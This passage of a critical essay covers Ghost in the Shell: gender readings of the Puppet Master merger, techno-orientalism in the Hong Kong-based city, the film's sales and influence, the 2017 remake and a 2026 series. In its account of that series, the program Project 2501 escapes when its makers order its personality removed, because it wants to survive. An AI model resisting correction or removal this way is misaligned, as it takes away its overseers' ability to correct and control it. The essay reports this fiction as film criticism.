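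Silvio's main objection is to the merger. In the translation he quotes, the Puppet Master tells Kusanagi, "you will bear my offspring onto the net itself". He finds this strange, because she and the Puppet Master become the new being together and she does not give birth to it. He thinks the language of childbearing makes her a mother anyway, and that waking in a child's body reinforces the idea. The Puppet Master enters her and takes control, which puts it in the position of the father even though it officially has no sex. Silvio concludes that the film promises an escape from traditional sex roles and then encourages the audience to accept them. He allows that it does not do so entirely, since viewers can still find the radical version in it. Wikipedia's article on the film has reported only the radical reading as his view, although he builds it up to argue against it.

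The argument about the camera is hard to answer because a viewer can check it by counting the naked men. The argument about motherhood is weaker, partly because it depends on a translation. Silvio acknowledges that he is discussing the translated film as part of American popular culture, but even in English the wording varies. The dub has "our varied offspring", which makes the two of them joint parents, although Kusanagi still bears the offspring. /Film's *Ghost In The Shell Ending Explained* describes the program itself as wanting to bear offspring.

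Silvio also seems to confuse the merged being with its descendants. The dub's "varied offspring" most naturally refers to the variants that the new being will later release into the network, and Ueno understands the plan this way too. If so, the line is not strange, and the child in Batou's safe house is the future parent of those offspring, in the only body Batou could find. Still, a scene about reproduction ends with the image of a child, and Silvio is writing mostly about images.

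### A new way to reproduce

Orbaugh agrees that the film is about reproduction, but she reads it as a search for a new kind. She starts with a joke in the first scene, where Batou complains about the noise in Kusanagi's brain and Kusanagi replies that she is having her period. (The dub replaces this with a line about a loose wire.) Her artificial body cannot menstruate, and the opening credits then show machines assembling it. Orbaugh calls this process replication. Technicians can rebuild Kusanagi as often as they like, but they only get another Kusanagi, with nothing mixed in from anyone else. The Puppet Master has the same problem with its copies, which makes its choice of Kusanagi as a partner look less arbitrary.

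Orbaugh describes the merger as "reproductive sex" between two limbless female torsos. Neither has a working womb, and no sexual organ is involved. She thinks such stories weaken the old rule that women's bodies are the ones others enter, because information can enter anyone. In the film, the male rubbish collector's mind is as vulnerable to hacking as the female interpreter's.

This is a good reply to Silvio's claim that entering Kusanagi makes the Puppet Master male. Kusanagi also enters the Puppet Master first, diving into it with Batou's help and seeing through its eyes before it takes over her voice. But the two do not have equal control once connected, so Silvio's complaint that Kusanagi is passive still has some force. Orbaugh herself does not find the ending very hopeful, since Kusanagi can resist surveillance only by giving up her body.

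Ueno goes further and calls the merger a strategy of cyborg feminism. He borrows from the critic Rey Chow, who rejects the opposition between man as human and woman as mechanical doll. In Chow's account, the feminist starts from the condition of being a doll, rather than denying it, and gives the doll a life of its own. For Ueno, Kusanagi does this by sacrificing her identity and her ghost to the Puppet Master.

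The merger is an odd sort of liberation. Women sacrificing themselves for someone else's future is an old idea, and Ueno's essay treats the Puppet Master as an allegory of information capitalism. On that reading, Kusanagi would escape her employer only to be absorbed into the economy as a whole. His reading works better if she keeps part of herself, as the last scene suggests, but that would mean she hasn't sacrificed her ghost.

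### A wedding or a double suicide

Aida sides with Silvio and adds evidence from the production. In a 1996 interview, Oshii said the film was a romance after all and that he had wanted the merger to be more romantic. He thought the ruined museum could stand in for a church, with the last bullet ringing off the armour plate like a bell. Aida hears something like a large bell when the snipers destroy the Puppet Master's shell. The theme song, which plays while the machines assemble Kusanagi's body, is about a god coming down for a marriage.

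Aida argues that Haraway's cyborg was supposed to do without this kind of union. Haraway wrote that the cyborg does not expect a heterosexual mate to make it whole, whereas Kusanagi begins the film divided and ends it joined to one. The film clearly presents the merger as a wedding, but whether it makes her whole is less clear, since the new being plans to send varied versions of itself into the network.

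Christopher Bolton's *From Wooden Cyborgs to Celluloid Souls* (2002) compares the film with Japanese puppet theatre, in which visible performers also bring artificial bodies to life. Bolton sees Kusanagi as both powerful and a victim. He likens the merger to the theatre's double suicides, in which lovers whom society keeps apart die together, hoping to be reunited. The student essay *Ghost in the Shell and the Origins of Animation* quotes a passage that describes such a death as partly "a willing transformation".

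*Soul and Body in Cyborg Anime* rejects the comparison because the Puppet Master wants to unite with Kusanagi, not to kill itself. That is mostly right, since the program hopes to die only after it has left offspring. But the comparison is useful for thinking about consent. The lovers in these plays have almost no choices left, and audiences still see the decision as the lovers' own. Osmond (2018), reviewing Bolton's later book on anime in *Books*, doubts that Kusanagi is a puppet because few anime heroes seem so reflective or independent. But that describes her behaviour, and somebody else still owns her body.

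### The recast voice

In 2008 Oshii released a revised version, *Ghost in the Shell 2.0*, with a casting change relevant to this dispute. A man, Iemasa Kayumi, voices the Puppet Master in the original Japanese soundtrack. According to FilmAffinity's *Ghost in the Shell 2.0*, a woman, Yoshiko Sakakibara, replaces him. Silver Emulsion's review *Ghost in the Shell 2.0* (2014) says the change makes some sense for a program in a female body, but criticizes the loss of the original's creepiness.

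The Puppet Master is much harder to hear as a father or a bridegroom when it has a woman's voice. Silvio could reply that its role in the scene still makes it male, since it proposes, enters and takes control. But two female bodies with two female voices make a poor picture of traditional marriage, so Silvio's and Aida's readings must have depended partly on the male voice. The change also weakens the radical reading somewhat, because the mismatch between voice and body helped make the Puppet Master's sex so hard to determine. It doesn't affect Silvio's complaint about how often Kusanagi is naked.

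## The Asian city, techno-orientalism and the film's influence

Newport City is set in Japan, but most of it looks like Hong Kong. Critics disagree about what it means for a Japanese director to base his vision of the future on another Asian city, and the debate has spread abroad, where the film found most of its audience.

### Why Newport City looks like Hong Kong

Oshii's Patlabor films had shown present-day Tokyo faithfully. For *Ghost in the Shell* he first thought of an Asian city, decided he could not invent a convincing one, and modeled the setting on the streets of Hong Kong. His artists sketched the city to stress how confusing and overwhelming it was. Atsushi Takeuchi, who designed the film's machines, said Hong Kong suited a story about a flood of information because old and new exist there in a strange relationship.

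In *The Future City as Imagined by Animated Films*, the architectural historian Igashi (2026) points out that the choice of Hong Kong was Oshii's idea, not Shirow's. Igashi traces the signboards to Kowloon, the elevated expressways to Tokyo and the canals to Venice, and compares the transport network to an integrated circuit. The later television series *Stand Alone Complex* moved Section 9 to an invented city off Kobe, modelled partly on a real Japanese science park, so the stories don't depend on Hong Kong.

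Data passing between cyberbrains is invisible, so the film-makers represent it with streets that have more signs than anyone could read. Signs also store information outside people's heads, a subject the Puppet Master raises in the Japanese version of its asylum speech. In the sequel, *Innocence*, Batou looks over another Asian-looking skyline and calls the city "a gigantic external memory", in the translation that Igashi quotes.

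About halfway through the film, the plot stops for some three minutes while Kusanagi travels by boat along the canals, without dialogue. She looks up and sees a woman with her own face at a window, and later the camera passes mannequins in a shop. She has been worrying that she may be only a manufactured thing, and now she knows that her face, at least, is not unique.

The composer, Kenji Kawai, wanted Bulgarian folk singers for the main theme but ended up with Japanese ones, who sing old Japanese words in Bulgarian-style harmony. Their voices return during the canal sequence. The soundtrack also includes a Cantonese pop song. Like the city, the music combines things from several places. Igashi thinks the effect depends on the viewer. Western audiences may find the city very unfamiliar, while Japanese audiences sense their everyday surroundings have become slightly strange.

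### What techno-orientalism means

In *Orientalism* (1978), the literary critic Edward Said argued that Western writers had invented a backward East to define themselves against it. In *Spaces of Identity* (1995), the media scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins described a newer version, "techno-orientalism". Theirs was the first book to define the term in print, according to *Technologizing Orientalism*, by Roh, Huang and Niu. By then Japanese companies were beating Western ones in cars and electronics. Morley and Robins reasoned that if the future was technological, and technology had become Japanese, the future seemed to be Japanese too. Westerners envied and feared this future, and imagined the Japanese as machines with "no feeling, no emotion, no humanity".

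Roh and colleagues extend the term to images of Asians as either too technological or not technological enough. As an example of what such images can do, they cite the killing of Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman whom two white car workers beat to death in Detroit in 1982. Chin had nothing to do with Japanese cars, but Roh and colleagues argue that his killers saw him as the embodiment of the Japanese car industry.

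### Ueno's two-way mirror

Ueno applied the idea to Oshii's film in 1996. He calls the stereotype of the robotic Japanese the "Japanoid", to make clear that it does not describe actual Japanese people. One of his examples is the German band Kraftwerk, who reportedly copied the machine-like gestures in their 1970s concerts from Japanese businessmen in Europe. He borrows Rey Chow's idea that people whose work has been transformed by technology, such as factory workers and women, come to look like automatons to others. He says the West sees Japan this way because the country adapted so thoroughly to new technology.

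The Japanese help to keep the stereotype going. Ueno compares techno-orientalism to a two-way mirror between Japan and the West. Westerners looking into it misunderstand Japan but also see something of themselves, while the Japanese, on the other side, use the Western picture to explain who they are. Ueno does not think anyone can remove the mirror and find the real Japan behind it. Anime (he uses the 1990s word "Japanimation") helps sustain techno-orientalism by supplying the futuristic Japan that foreign audiences expect.

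Ueno describes Japan's relations with its neighbours using the term "sub-empire", which he borrows from the cultural theorist Chen Kuan-Hsing. A sub-empire is a secondary empire that depends on a larger one and dominates through culture and money more than through armies. Ueno thinks Japanese popular culture imagines a Japan that is neither Western nor Asian, and that the Asian-looking cities it depicts help people forget Japan's real position in Asia. Hong Kong is an awkward model for such a city because Japan occupied it from 1941 to 1945.

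So far Ueno has treated the film as a symptom. He allows that Kusanagi's merger might be a way of refusing to be an automaton, but says that such refusals always break down in Japanese popular culture. He also sees criticism in the setting, however. Oshii pictures the information economy as the streets and canals of Hong Kong and fills them with Japanese objects, gestures and music. Ueno writes that Oshii thereby "unconsciously criticizes the sub-imperialism of Japan", because the audience sees Japanese culture spread over someone else's city, as it would be in a cultural empire.

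The mirror is the more useful half of this argument because it explains how a Japanese film can confirm a Western stereotype without anyone intending it. The unconscious criticism is harder to assess, since Ueno could find it in almost any Japanese film set in a borrowed city, and Oshii's comments about Hong Kong are about noise and signs. The Gavel affair is better evidence, though Ueno doesn't use it, because there the film openly shows Japan cheating in its dealings with a weaker country.

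### Why Japanese stories side with the monster

Ueno explains the city better than he explains the film's sympathy for the Puppet Master. Orbaugh offers a historical explanation for that sympathy, which she calls the "Frankenstein syndrome". Chow had used "King Kong syndrome" for the West's habit of treating other parts of the world as a source of monsters for its entertainment. Orbaugh looks at the same relationship from the monster's point of view and argues that people the West calls monstrous begin to see themselves that way.

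When Japan reopened to the world in the mid-nineteenth century, it met Western scientists who claimed to have proved that Asians were inferior. Within fifty years it had modern industry, medicine and a colonial empire. It fought with the Allies in the First World War and helped found the League of Nations, but the other founders refused to include a statement of racial equality in the League's charter. Orbaugh compares this with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, in which the creature learns to speak in the hope that people will overlook his body, but they reject him anyway. She argues that Japanese artists therefore tend to tell such stories from the hybrid's point of view. She also connects their many female cyborgs to the way Western powers treated Japan as feminine.

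The asylum scene fits this theory well. The Puppet Master has mastered the officials' language and argues with them about genetics and philosophy, yet Nakamura still calls its demand ridiculous. But there are simpler explanations for the sympathy. Shirow, quoted by Orbaugh, said that Japanese children grow up with friendly cartoon robots such as Astro Boy and Doraemon. Western writers have also taken the monster's side. Shelley let her creature tell his own story for several chapters, and in *Blade Runner* (1982) a dying android gives the most moving speech. These examples do not refute Orbaugh, who says only that this point of view is rare in North American work.

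Her theory explains less about the film's use of Hong Kong. Japan was an outsider among the Western powers, but it also ruled Korea and Taiwan and once occupied Hong Kong. A Japanese film that models its city on Hong Kong belongs at least partly to that imperial history.

### Can a Japanese film be techno-orientalist?

Igashi thinks so, and describes Oshii's link between cyberspace and Asian imagery as "a form of techno-orientalism". Roh and colleagues also allow for this answer. They say people in both East and West make such images, and that Asian artists may absorb and repeat a dehumanising pattern.

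They report a stronger version of the charge, made by the critic Kumiko Sato in 2004. American cyberpunk, the 1980s science fiction of hackers and corporations, had treated Japan as the future. Sato argued that this flattering picture helped to revive *nihonjinron*, an older belief in an essential Japanese superiority. One of her examples is *Ghost in the Shell*, which has a strong female cyborg and a weaker male companion. In her reading, the man stands for the Western idea of the self and the woman who embraces technology stands for Japan. Togusa fits this reading, but Batou doesn't, since he saves Kusanagi from a tank and then from a sniper.

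Roh and colleagues themselves, however, ask whether techno-orientalism is still orientalist when Asians are its main authors and seem not to care what Westerners think. Oshii's film also lacks the worst part of the stereotype, since its Asian characters are not unfeeling. The one with the most machinery in her body spends much of the story worrying about her soul. By Morley and Robins's standard, the film looks more like a response to techno-orientalism than an example of it.

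The film is still open to a smaller complaint, that Oshii used Hong Kong much as the novelist William Gibson used Tokyo. Gibson, an American-Canadian who set much of his cyberpunk in Japan, called Tokyo his "handiest prop shop", in a line quoted by Roh and colleagues. None of the film's main characters comes from Hong Kong, and the people along the canals appear only as background. Oshii doesn't portray them as less than human, but he shows little interest in them.

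### A hit on American videotape

No Japanese film had ever led the video sales chart of *Billboard*, an American trade magazine, until Oshii's did so in August 1996, with more than 200,000 cassettes sold. By 2002 it had sold more than 1.6 million videos worldwide, including more than a million in the United States but only a little over 100,000 in Japan. The critic Roger Ebert had given the film three stars out of four but thought it "too complex and murky to reach a large audience".

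Its success in cinemas is less clear. The usual figures are about $10 million in ticket sales and a budget of about $3 million. Writers often call the original release a box-office failure, but these figures don't show whether the producers lost money, because cinemas and distributors keep part of the takings. The film received five nominations at the Annie Awards, the American prizes for animation, and lost all five to *Toy Story*.

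In *Soul and Body in Cyborg Anime*, Satoshi Tsukamoto describes a similar divide in his classroom. Students from the United States, France and Germany treated the film as "a kind of sacred script", while few of his Japanese students knew even its Japanese title. One teacher's classes are weak evidence, but the sales figures show the same pattern. Ueno would say that foreigners were buying the futuristic Japan they already imagined. Another possible explanation is that Japanese viewers had far more anime to choose from.

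### *The Matrix* and other debts

The film's best-documented influence is on *The Matrix* (1999). Its producer, Joel Silver, recalled that the Wachowskis, who wrote and directed it, showed him *Ghost in the Shell* and told him, "We wanna do that for real."

Some of what the Wachowskis took from *Ghost in the Shell* has to be inferred. Characters in *The Matrix* enter a simulated world through a socket in the back of the neck, where Section 9's officers also plug in their cables. Brain sockets were already common in cyberpunk, but these are very close in position and appearance. The green symbols that run down the screens in *The Matrix* resemble the green digits in Oshii's opening credits, which a computer graphics director made by converting the names of the staff into code. Simon Whiteley, who designed the symbols for *The Matrix*, has said that he took them from his wife's Japanese cookbooks,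 though the Wachowskis may still have got the general idea from Oshii.

The Wachowskis did not borrow the Puppet Master's request for asylum. In *The Matrix* (1999), the machines keep humans prisoner, and nobody asks whether a program deserves protection. The nearest parallel comes in *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003), where two programs smuggle their daughter Sati to safety because she has no assigned purpose and will otherwise be deleted. Her case for protection is stronger than the Puppet Master's because she has never hacked anyone. But the Wachowskis could have developed this plot from their own story, so the resemblance doesn't establish influence.

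James Cameron called Oshii's film "a stunning work of speculative fiction". Viewers have compared it with his *Avatar* (2009), in which a man controls a second body from a distance, but Cameron is usually said to have written his first treatment in 1994, before Oshii's film came out. Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001) can also be compared with Oshii's film, but it grew out of a 1969 short story by Brian Aldiss. Admiration and similar themes do not show that Oshii's film influenced either one. Its influence on the figure skater Yuzuru Hanyu is clearer, because he used a piece of Kawai's score in an ice show about the meaning of life.

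### The 2017 remake

Rupert Sanders's American live-action version has no Puppet Master. Its heroine, Mira Killian, has a human brain in a body built by Hanka Robotics. While hunting a terrorist named Kuze, she learns that Hanka used her as a test subject and that 98 people died before the operation worked. Kuze is an earlier subject whom Hanka discarded. He invites her to join him in a network of minds, and she refuses.

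In the remake, a wronged human replaces the program that wanted recognition, and the heroine turns down the merger. Consent matters more in the remake than in Oshii's film. Mira's doctor asks for her consent before treating her and later admits that Hanka never needed it. Consent is a serious subject, but focusing on it removes the Puppet Master's problem, because nobody has to argue that Mira is a person.

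The choice of Scarlett Johansson, a white American, for the lead set off a long public dispute. More than 100,000 people signed a petition asking the studio to recast the part, and critics accused it of whitewashing, the practice of giving Asian roles to white actors. Oshii defended the casting, arguing that the Major's body is not her original one and so need not look Japanese. That is true within the story, but the protesters were objecting to who gets leading roles in Hollywood, and the fact that anyone could play the Major doesn't justify choosing a white star.

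The script made matters worse. Mira discovers that she was once a Japanese girl named Motoko Kusanagi, and that Hanka put her brain in a white woman's body. A white actress therefore plays a Japanese heroine to the end, though a generous viewer could take this as a story about whitewashing in which the company is the villain.

*Soul and Body in Cyborg Anime* finds techno-orientalism in an early scene of the American remake, where geisha robots attack the guests at a business meeting. Tsukamoto describes the robots' faces as inhuman, merciless and cold. The scene is a much clearer case than Oshii's use of Hong Kong, since American film-makers turned a Japanese stereotype into a threatening machine.

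### The 2026 television series

The Japanese studio Science SARU returned to the manga for its series *The Ghost in the Shell*, which began on 7 July 2026, according to its official website. Its ten episodes cover all of Shirow's original book. In *Science Saru's The Ghost In The Shell Exceeded Our Expectations*, a conversation published by Colbert (2026), the critic Chris Person calls the series much closer to a police procedural and contrasts it with Oshii's "transcendental, almost Catholic interpretation". Gaur (2026) reported in *Science Saru's New 'Ghost In The Shell' Takes Shape In Annecy* that the studio refused to use generative AI tools.

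The series' writers added a fuller past for the Puppet Master to Shirow's story, according to the Japanese entertainment site Cho Animedia. Moe Sucks' fan blog post *The Ghost in the Shell Ep. 8* (2026) recounts how Project 2501 surprises its makers by learning so well. Nakamura complains, "I don't recall hiring you to create a world champion board game player." He later orders the team to remove its personality, but by then it wants to survive. It escapes, builds a body and asks Japan for asylum, but Section 6 destroys the body.

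The Puppet Master's fear is easier to understand here than in the film, because its programmers plan to erase whatever makes it an individual, whereas in the film they try to isolate it. The request again goes unanswered, but this time the characters argue about it afterwards. Kusanagi calls the program's emergence one of the "greatest events in human history". Batou calls it "a brat who ran to Section 9" to get rid of its parent, and thinks that more programs like it would threaten humanity. His worry is a better reason for caution than anything Nakamura says in the laboratory scene of Oshii's film, although a dangerous being can still be a person.

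Moe Sucks' *The Ghost in the Shell Ep. 10* (2026) describes the merger, which happens in the last episode. By the time the Puppet Master reaches Kusanagi, a sniper has destroyed her body, and her ghost is in a crude robot head with limited battery power. The Puppet Master explains that one threat could destroy all its copies, even slightly altered ones, because its system has "none of the fluctuations or play needed for aging or evolution". This explanation is fuller than the one in Oshii's version, though a program this capable could presumably add some randomness to its own code.

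Kusanagi accepts the proposal, so the series settles a point Oshii's film leaves open. She is hardly in a better position to consent, since she may die when the batteries run out. The new being wakes in an androgynous male body and makes silly faces in front of Batou, which Moe Sucks takes as a sign that Kusanagi's personality has survived. The male body also removes the image of a child that troubled Silvio. In October 2026 Science SARU announced that it was making another *Ghost in the Shell* animation.

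### In debates about AI

There are few documented cases of AI researchers, lawyers or policymakers using the film, and most concern its gadgets, which engineers can build without taking a position on whether a program can be a person. The Japanese engineer Masahiko Inami has credited *Ghost in the Shell* as an inspiration for his work on optical camouflage, in which a coat appears transparent because a projector displays the background on it. In 2014 a Japanese project began bringing researchers and companies together to build other technology from the franchise.

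Among lawyers, Giddens has written at length about the manga but does not argue for rights for software. The European Parliament had an obvious opportunity to cite the Puppet Master in 2017, when it raised the idea of electronic persons, but its resolution does not mention the character. It opens instead with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and the robots of the Czech playwright Karel Čapek. Frankenstein's monster is far better known to legislators, and the Puppet Master never raises liability for damage, the resolution's main subject.
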